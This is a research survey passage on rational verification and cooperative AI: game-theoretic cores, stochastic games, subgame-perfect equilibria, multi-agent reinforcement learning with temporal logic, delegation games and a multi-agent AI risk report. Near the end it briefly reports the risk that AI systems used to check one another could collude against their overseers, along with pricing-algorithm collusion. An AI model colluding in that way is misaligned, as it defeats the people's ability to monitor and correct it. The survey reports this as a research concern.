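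Steeples and colleagues found that games with mean payoffs can have an empty core if they have three or more players. In such games an agent that is already doing well may still want more, so the argument for LTL goals breaks down. A later paper, Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)*, gives an example. Play can move from the start to one of three dead ends, which pay the three players as follows:

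| Dead end | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Pair that would rather deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3, to m |
| m | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3, to b |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2, to t |

Staying at the start is not stable either, because players 1 and 2 would rather go to t. But if everyone's payoff at the start were 1, staying there would be in the core. Each pair could still move to its preferred dead end, but one member would get only 1 there and so gain nothing.

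Steeples and colleagues had shown that E-Core is in Σ₂ᵖ for memoryless strategies, but they had no upper bound for strategies in general. An algorithm cannot simply guess a strategy whose memory may be arbitrarily large. In a paper whose conference version appeared in 2024, Gutierrez, Lin, Najib, Steeples and Wooldridge avoided this problem by working with payoffs instead.

For each group, they consider every combination of payoffs that it can guarantee its members whatever the other players do. These combinations form a finite union of polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, and each face corresponds to a linear inequality. In the example, players 2 and 3 can guarantee any payoffs with x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 1. A group can improve on an outcome for all its members exactly when their payoffs lie strictly inside one of its polyhedra. An outcome in the core must therefore have payoffs that lie on or beyond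 at least one face of every polyhedron of every group. The payoffs (1, 1, 1) meet this condition for players 2 and 3 because they lie on the face x₃ = 1.

The core is non-empty if and only if one face can be chosen from each polyhedron so that some outcome all the players can achieve together lies on or beyond every chosen face. A non-empty core therefore always contains an outcome whose payoffs are short to write down, even if the strategies behind it are very large. An algorithm can guess and check those payoffs. Checking whether some group could do better is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. From this, Gutierrez and colleagues derived tight complexity bounds for E-Core and A-Core with LTL and GR(1) properties, allowing strategies any finite amount of memory.

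In another of their examples, two players start in a state m and must agree on where to go next. One destination gives a payoff to player 1, the other gives one to player 2, and both lead back to m. If the players never agree, they get nothing, yet this can be a Nash equilibrium. It is not in the core, because the two could take turns and get an average payoff of ¼ each. To take turns, they must remember which destination they visited last.

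The abstract calls the core "particularly relevant for cooperative AI systems" because it can model cooperation between agents whose goals are not fully aligned. The paper supports this with examples such as the one about taking turns, but it does not study actual AI systems. It also assumes that agents can already make binding agreements, and how AI agents could come to trust one another's commitments is a separate problem.

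### Systems with chance

All the models so far are deterministic, so the agents' choices fix the next state, but real networks lose messages and machines fail. Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, studied concurrent stochastic games, in which the agents' joint action determines the probability of each possible next state. Strategies may choose actions at random and have infinite memory. An agent achieves its LTL goal only if the goal holds with probability one.

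In one example, a sender and a receiver want to transfer n blocks of data over a noisy network. A block can go through only when both are in communicating mode. Each block is lost with probability p, and a loss sends them back to the beginning. If both always communicate, every attempt has a positive chance of success and they can keep trying forever, so the transfer eventually succeeds with probability one. Both staying idle is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can transfer data alone, so the answer to A-Nash for "the data eventually arrives" is no. The answer to A-Core is yes, because the pair can guarantee success together.

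Under Gutierrez and colleagues' definition, profiles in the core are not always Pareto-optimal, although the researchers remark that they are. A profile is Pareto-optimal if no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the game with p and q, keeping p true and q false is in the core, but player 2 could achieve its goal without making player 1 worse off.

E-Nash, A-Nash, E-Core and A-Core are all 2EXPTIME-complete in this setting, as in the deterministic one. The algorithm for E-Nash follows the earlier punishment method. The parity automata have doubly exponentially many states, but only exponentially many numbers label those states. Existing algorithms for stochastic parity games take time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of labels, so the total remains doubly exponential. The last step, finding a joint strategy that achieves all the winners' goals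 and the property with probability one, takes time polynomial in the size of the parity game.

The lower bound now comes from the single-agent case, where checking an LTL property with chance is already 2EXPTIME-complete. This makes some easier problems much harder, though the main ones stay in the same class. Checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium goes from PSPACE-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete, and checking whether a given group deviation is beneficial goes from being in PSPACE to being 2EXPTIME-complete. The core is still never empty, but Gutierrez and colleagues left open whether every such game has a Nash equilibrium. They did not implement the method.

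The authors are again listed alphabetically, so the order does not show how Hammond, Lin and Najib divided the work. Lin had already published on verifying randomised protocols, and the paper's larger example is a set of servers that exchange messages over unreliable channels. This suggests Lin's influence but does not prove it. In that example, each server's inbox has a fixed capacity. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023), from Lin's university in Kaiserslautern and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, removes that limit. Verification with the core then becomes undecidable for LTL goals, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, but it remains decidable for a restricted class of goals that includes reaching a target and avoiding a danger.

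An agent that cares only about certainty is indifferent between a 99% chance of success and no chance at all. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) instead let agents maximise the probability of achieving their goals. In this more natural setting, E-Nash is undecidable with only three players, even if they take turns and do not randomise. The proof uses two-counter machines, simple devices that can carry out any computation. It turns each machine into a game that has a suitable equilibrium exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

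Earlier work by others had needed nine players. E-Nash becomes PSPACE-complete if strategies are memoryless or if their memory is at most a fixed power of the number of states. Checking a given profile is decidable in every case Hyland and colleagues studied.

### Threats that no agent would carry out

Much of this work relies on Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out. In the warehouse, a robot could threaten to crash into another, but it would then get −999 itself at every later step. An analyst who uses Nash equilibrium may therefore report a failure that sensible agents would avoid. In the game with p and q, for example, GF(p ∧ q) fails in some Nash equilibria but holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

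Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, raise this objection and note that two of the group's papers on complexity consider only Nash equilibria. Their own version of the problem has a leader, which stands for the system under test and follows a given strategy. They ask whether the leader's objective holds for every rational response by the other players. Players take turns in their games. For most kinds of payoff, the switch to subgame-perfect equilibrium does not change the complexity:

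| What the players want | All Nash responses | All subgame-perfect responses |
|---|---|---|
| To satisfy a parity condition | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| To reach a target as fast as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| To keep an energy level from falling below zero | undecidable | undecidable |
| A high total reward, with later rewards counting less | decidability unknown | decidability unknown |
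| A high mean payoff | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, rather than yes as for an NP-complete problem. These results weaken any computational argument for Nash equilibrium, at least for turn-based games with parity or mean-payoff objectives. They do not carry over directly to concurrent games, or to LTL goals, which must first be translated into parity conditions, a step that takes a lot of computation.

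Some mean-payoff games have no equilibrium under the stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the leader's strategy leaves the other players without a rational response, it therefore passes the test whatever the objective. A-Nash is likewise true of every property in a game without equilibria. Brice (2026) calls this problem "the temptation of chaos" in a chapter on the limits of rational verification in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a thesis posted in May 2026.

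Brice and colleagues propose to remedy this by testing the leader against responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so the test can use a small ε when exact equilibria do not exist. For mean payoffs and subgame-perfect equilibrium, this version of the problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems.

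Brice's thesis also covers stochastic games. If players maximise their expected payoffs, it is undecidable whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges. The problem becomes NP-complete if all players are extremely averse to risk. Requiring a goal to hold with probability one is similarly averse to risk, since any chance of failure counts as failure. This may help explain why the 2021 results on probability one were possible, while the later problem of maximising probabilities proved undecidable.

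### Najib's logic for guaranteed payoffs

In August 2026 Najib returned to groups and payoffs with a sole-authored paper, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026). It extends ATL*, a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can achieve. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that group C has a strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do. Najib adds minimum mean payoffs that the same strategy must also guarantee.

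The main example has two robots that move heavy pallets from a left and a right loading bay. Both must choose the same bay to make a delivery, which earns 4 for the production line that the bay serves. At the staging area, other traffic may block the aisle and force the robots into a recovery state, where each line loses 1. The aisle is always clear on the next attempt. The robots' goal is to serve both lines infinitely often and give each the highest possible average payoff.

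If the robots alternate between bays and traffic blocks them whenever it can, the play repeats every six steps: staging, recovery, left delivery, staging, recovery, right delivery. Each line earns 4 and loses 2 per cycle, an average of 2/6 = ⅓ per step. No strategy can guarantee both lines more than ⅓. With constant blocking, every delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two lines' combined total, so their combined average is at most ⅔. The robots need to remember only which bay they served last, but without any memory they cannot guarantee that both lines keep getting deliveries.

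More memory can bring higher guarantees. Suppose the agent from the work on equilibrium design, which earns 1 per step in loop A and 0 in loop B, must visit B infinitely often. Without memory, it can do no better than alternate between the loops, for an average of ½. With finite memory, it can visit B once every k steps and average 1 − 1/k, but it has to count to k. With infinite memory, it can visit B at ever longer intervals and average exactly 1. The earlier conclusion that no equilibrium satisfies GF B without a subsidy therefore holds only for finite-memory strategies. Najib proves that, in general, finite memory can achieve any threshold below the best possible with infinite memory, but the amount needed may grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator.

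The cost of checking a formula depends on the strategies allowed and on how many payoffs have thresholds:

| Strategies | One payoff, with temporal goals | Several payoffs, with temporal goals | Several payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Finite memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | coNP-complete |
| Unlimited memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | open | coNP-complete |

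With finite memory, adding payoff guarantees to ATL* therefore does not raise its worst-case complexity, which was already 2EXPTIME-complete.

ATL* can express the core for LTL goals, but the same approach does not work for mean payoffs in the new logic. The usual formula is true when there is a run on which no group whose members all miss their goals has a strategy to achieve them all. This works because achieving a goal means the same thing on every run. With mean payoffs, a group deviates if all its members can get more than they get on the current run, so the threshold changes from run to run. Najib's formulas can contain only fixed numbers, so they can express that a group can improve on payoffs of ⅓ each, but not that it can improve on the payoffs of the current run. Najib suggests that a logic able to name strategies and compare their payoffs could express this.

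## Hammond: from verification to cooperative AI, 2021 to 2026

Rational verification needs a complete model of the game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2021) dropped that requirement. Its algorithm, Almanac, lets a team of agents learn by trial and error in an environment whose rules and probabilities they do not know. As in all reinforcement learning, the agents act, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their policies (their rules for choosing actions) to earn more.

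All the agents try to maximise the same objective, the weighted sum of the probabilities that several given LTL formulas hold. In rational verification, each agent has its own goal and may stop others from achieving theirs. Almanac leaves out this conflict so that it can work without the model.

### Turning formulas into rewards

Almanac first translates each formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often, which is a simpler rule than that of the parity automata in Najib's algorithm. For GF p, the automaton enters an accepting state each time p is true. For FG p ("from some point on, p is always true"), it has to guess when p has become permanently true. Almanac turns such guesses into extra actions, so the agents learn when to make them.

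Almanac then combines the automata with the game, as Najib's algorithm does, and the agents learn in the resulting product game. They get a reward of 1 whenever an automaton is in an accepting state. Each reward multiplies the later rewards for that formula by a factor γ, slightly below 1, but time that passes without a reward doesn't reduce them. The rewards for a run that satisfies the formula therefore add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however long the gaps between them. The total for a run with only f visits to accepting states is (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ).

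The factor γ has to be close enough to 1. With γ = 0.9, a run that satisfies the formula earns 10 and a run with five visits earns about 4.1. A policy that always makes five visits and then stops would therefore beat one that satisfies the formula 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, which averages 4. With γ = 0.99, the first policy averages 4.9 and the second averages 40, so the agents learn the right one.

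Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable γ always exists. Their proof assumes that there is a largest number of visits to accepting states among the runs that fail. In a game with chance there may be no such number, because a run can return to an accepting state any number of times before failing. The result probably still holds, because for any one policy the reward from failing runs becomes negligible compared with 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

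Ordinary reinforcement learning updates its estimate of a state's value after every step, using its estimate for the next state. In a loop without rewards, inflated estimates can persist because each is based on the next and nothing reduces them. Almanac updates its estimates for the states it has passed through only when it receives a reward or reaches a state with an estimated value of zero.

LTL does not distinguish between fast and slow ways of satisfying a formula, which Steeples later counted as a shortcoming of the group's work. Almanac learns a second set of values that favour quick rewards, and uses them only to choose between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the formulas.

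### What Almanac guarantees, and how it performed

The main theorem covers two versions of the algorithm. If each agent stores only its own policy, the team approaches a local optimum, where no agent could raise the team's score by changing its policy alone. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but only of a game in which all agents have the same objective. If every agent stores the whole team's policy and they share a source of random numbers, the team approaches the global optimum, but this takes more memory and computation. In both versions, some error remains unless the policies are flexible enough, as a very large neural network would be.

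The theorem describes what happens in the limit and does not bound how long learning takes. It also assumes that the game is finite, that learning rates shrink at suitable relative speeds, and that under any policy every state of the product game can be reached from every other. Taken literally, the last assumption excludes formulas such as "never crash", because the automaton can never leave its failed state after a crash. Almanac restarts play at random intervals during training, which may avoid this problem in practice.

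Hammond and colleagues generated ten random games for each combination of size, number of agents and number of formulas. They trained Almanac for 5,000 episodes on each game and used PRISM, a model checker for systems with chance, to compare the learned policies with the true optimum. PRISM could check 75 combinations, with up to 512 states and five agents. Across these, the error averaged about 0.21 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, on a scale where satisfying every formula with certainty scores 1. These are large errors for such small games. They did not clearly grow with the number of states or agents, which is somewhat encouraging for larger problems, but PRISM ran out of time or memory on the larger combinations. With two formulas and four or five agents, it could not check games with more than 32 states.

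### Learning when the agents' goals conflict

Five years later, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reintroduced conflict between agents. Each agent in its games has its own formula and a minimum probability of satisfying it. The agents try to learn strategies that form an ε-equilibrium, where the payoffs are their probabilities of success and ε is 0.05.

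Their formulas describe episodes of limited length, which makes the problem easier in two ways. An ordinary finite automaton can check each episode when it ends, so an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An equilibrium in randomised strategies also always exists, whereas for endless games with chance it is often unknown whether one does.

Adalat and colleagues proved that one learning method, Nash-Q, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. Nash-Q is slow because it solves a small game at every state, and it finished within the 96-hour limit on only one of their eight test games. For the other seven, they used faster methods that have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

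To check the minimum probabilities statistically, they fix the strategies after training and play 1,000 new episodes. With 95% confidence, an agent's true probability of success lies within √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043 of the observed frequency. This check needs no model of the game, so it avoids the limit Hammond and colleagues met with PRISM.

Adalat and colleagues reported their main results for the most successful agent in each game. That agent succeeded more than 90% of the time in six of the eight games, but its opponents often did badly. A coin-collecting game and the Stag Hunt were the only games in which all agents provably met their minimums in all five training runs. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each can play safe by hunting alone.

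The check for equilibrium is much weaker. It freezes the other agents' strategies, trains each agent a little longer and adds up the improvements. In one game, a guard chases an intruder across a slippery grid. The learned guard almost never caught the intruder, and the check found no improvement. Yet Adalat and colleagues calculate elsewhere in the paper that the guard can secure a capture probability of about 0.13 against any opponent. The extra training therefore missed a better strategy for the guard, so the learned strategies were not an equilibrium, even within the tolerance of 0.05.

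### When agents misread the people they act for

An agent may play its part in an equilibrium perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who each hand their decisions to an agent. Every outcome then has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the people. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe what can go wrong:

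- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with those of its own person. After rescaling both sets of payoffs so that only the preferences matter, it is 1 minus half the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- **Individual capability** is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the available payoff that the agent misses. An agent that always gives the best response to the others scores 1.
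- **Collective alignment** is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's preferences and the agents' total welfare, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
- **Collective capability** is the share of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents close by working together, if each is individually capable.

Their example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the motorway (A) or the beach road (B). A car that has the road to itself gets 6 on A or 2 on B. If both take A, each loses 3 and ends up with 3. If both take B, each loses 2 and ends up with 0.

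Each car does better on A whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take A, and the average payoff is 3. If the cars agree to split up, the average is 4. Their collective capability is 0 at the equilibrium, 1 if they always split up, and ½ if they do so on half their trips. With the distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35.

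Suppose the first passenger prefers the beach road, B, and has the first car's payoffs with the roads swapped: 6 alone on B, 2 alone on A, 3 if both cars are on B and 0 if both are on A. The second passenger has the same payoffs as the second car. The first car's individual alignment is then about 0.18.

| First passenger prefers | First car prefers | Cars act | Roads taken (first, second) | Passengers' average |
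|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | alone | A, A | 3 |
| A | A | together | A, B or B, A | 4 |
| B | A | alone | A, A | 1.5 |
| B | A | together | A, B or B, A | 2 or 6 |
| B | B | alone | B, A | 6 |

When the first car misreads its passenger, cooperation between the cars could turn out well or badly for the passengers. Both ways of splitting up are equally good for the cars, but one gives the passengers an average of 2 and the other 6. Correcting the first car's preferences solves the problem without any cooperation. But when both passengers prefer A, even perfectly aligned cars end up in a traffic jam unless they cooperate.

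Individual capability has to describe what the agents do when they act alone. If the cars split up, the car on B is giving its worst possible response to the car on A, so anyone who measured its capability from that outcome would mistake cooperation for incompetence. The paper's method of estimating capability therefore assumes observations of the agents both alone and together.

The main theorem bounds how far the people's average payoff can fall short of the best possible:

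shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term comes from misalignment. In it, IAᵢ is individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is how much person i has at stake, n is the number of people and K is a constant. In the brackets, w\* is the agents' best average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average that their individual mistakes allow. The brackets therefore sum the average payoff lost through those mistakes and through imperfect collective capability (CC). The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the people's scale, and R corrects for agents that exaggerate or understate their person's stakes to different degrees.

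Because of R, even perfectly aligned and capable agents are certain only to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, which may not maximise the people's total welfare. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as "both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes in general. The last row of the table is an exception to "necessary", since both passengers get their best possible outcome although the two cars' preferences differ.

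In experiments on random games with about ten outcomes, the people's welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Capability was much harder to estimate from data than alignment, because agents of fixed ability may never reveal the better and worse outcomes they could have reached.

Rational verification takes each agent's goal as given, but it can represent part of this problem. An analyst could write the car's goal as γ₁ and the passenger's wish as the property φ, and then check whether φ holds in every equilibrium. In the third row, it would not. Unlike this check, the four measures distinguish misread wishes from individual mistakes and failures to cooperate, and they show how large each problem is. However, the agents in their model choose only once, so the model cannot express properties over time such as "always eventually".

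### The risks of many agents

Hammond extended the argument from small games to AI in general as lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report. It has 44 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. Cooperative AI mostly studies how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate, but the report also covers cases where cooperation between machines is the danger.

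"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, so it includes overfishing as well as war. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing algorithms jointly keep prices high.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Hammond and colleagues say that the list may be incomplete and that the factors overlap. Most of them concern matters that rational verification usually settles by assumption:

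| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Usual assumption in rational verification |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information causes deception, conflict or failed coordination | Agents see the whole game and know each other's goals |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections transforms the group's behaviour | The agents and their connections are fixed |
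| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choice of agents, favours bad behaviour | The modeller supplies the goals |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that keep adapting to each other set off feedback loops | Agents have already settled into an equilibrium |
| Commitment and trust | Agents lose joint gains because they cannot make credible promises | Agreements are either absent (Nash equilibrium) or perfectly binding (the core) |
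| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with new goals or abilities | Each agent's goal and possible actions are known in advance |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new attacks and new weak points | No agent can act outside the model |

One experiment in the report shows how much an analysis can miss by assuming equilibrium. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while copies without this training failed twice.

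In a simple model, two drivers each pick a side and both want the ambulance to get through, which it does only if they pick the same side. If neither driver randomises, the ambulance gets through in every equilibrium, so the answer to A-Nash is yes. The trained models failed because each played its part in a different equilibrium. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers trained the clash into the models and the models are now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating.

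They do not expect the same of conflict, which comes from the agents' incentives. Their example is GovSim, a test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more.

Most safety research tries to make a single AI system reliable and obedient. Hammond and colleagues give three main reasons why this is not enough:

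- Agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.
- Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network of systems.
- A group of agents can acquire dangerous abilities or goals that no member has alone.

The first reason has the strongest support because it can be proved. Sourbut and colleagues construct two-player games in which both agents are perfectly aligned and individually capable, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as the range of payoffs allows. The other two reasons rest on examples, and their seriousness depends on how people deploy the systems. The report adds that some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these methods could fail if the two systems cooperated against their overseers.

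By design, the report is mainly technical and contains little about the benefits of systems with many agents, such as greater robustness and help with human cooperation.

### How much came from rational verification

The connection is clearest in the 2021 learning paper. Gutierrez and Wooldridge are co-authors, and its method of combining a game with automata for LTL formulas resembles the first step of Najib's algorithm. The paper cites *Rational Verification* from 2016, but only as an example of work that had not covered chance or learning agents. The 2021 paper's product game and rewards build on research about single agents that learn to satisfy temporal logic, so the method has at least two sources.

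Adalat and colleagues cite both the 2016 paper and Almanac, so the group's work reached later research on learning. But they describe Almanac as restricted to cooperative agents, and say their use of equilibria was inspired by rational synthesis, the related field that Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig helped to start.

The delegation paper's links to the group are personal. It cites no work on rational verification, but its acknowledgements thank Wooldridge, Abate and Hyland for discussions. Its measure of collective capability starts from the worst Nash equilibrium, an approach that Sourbut and colleagues credit to the "price of anarchy", a 1999 measure of how much worse off a group is when its members act selfishly, though it may resemble A-Nash. A contribution statement also makes credit easier to assign than in the group's papers that list authors alphabetically. Hammond conceived the initial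 direction and most of the results on estimating the measures from data, while Sourbut conceived and proved most of the bounds.

Hammond is the only one of the risks report's 44 authors who belongs to the rational verification group. The report cites the delegation paper for the claim that alignment alone does not prevent conflict. Its discussion of threats cites a 2007 paper by Harrenstein and others, which predates rational verification by six years. Its review of related work discusses earlier agendas for cooperative AI and surveys of AI risk but does not mention rational verification.

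The report most closely resembles the group's work on equilibrium design. It recommends research on how a designer could reward agents for cooperating and how agents could reward one another. The group's papers on subsidies and on gifts of energy cover the same subjects. For these ideas the report cites research on learning agents, and a footnote says that it focuses on machine learning within a vast literature on incentives.
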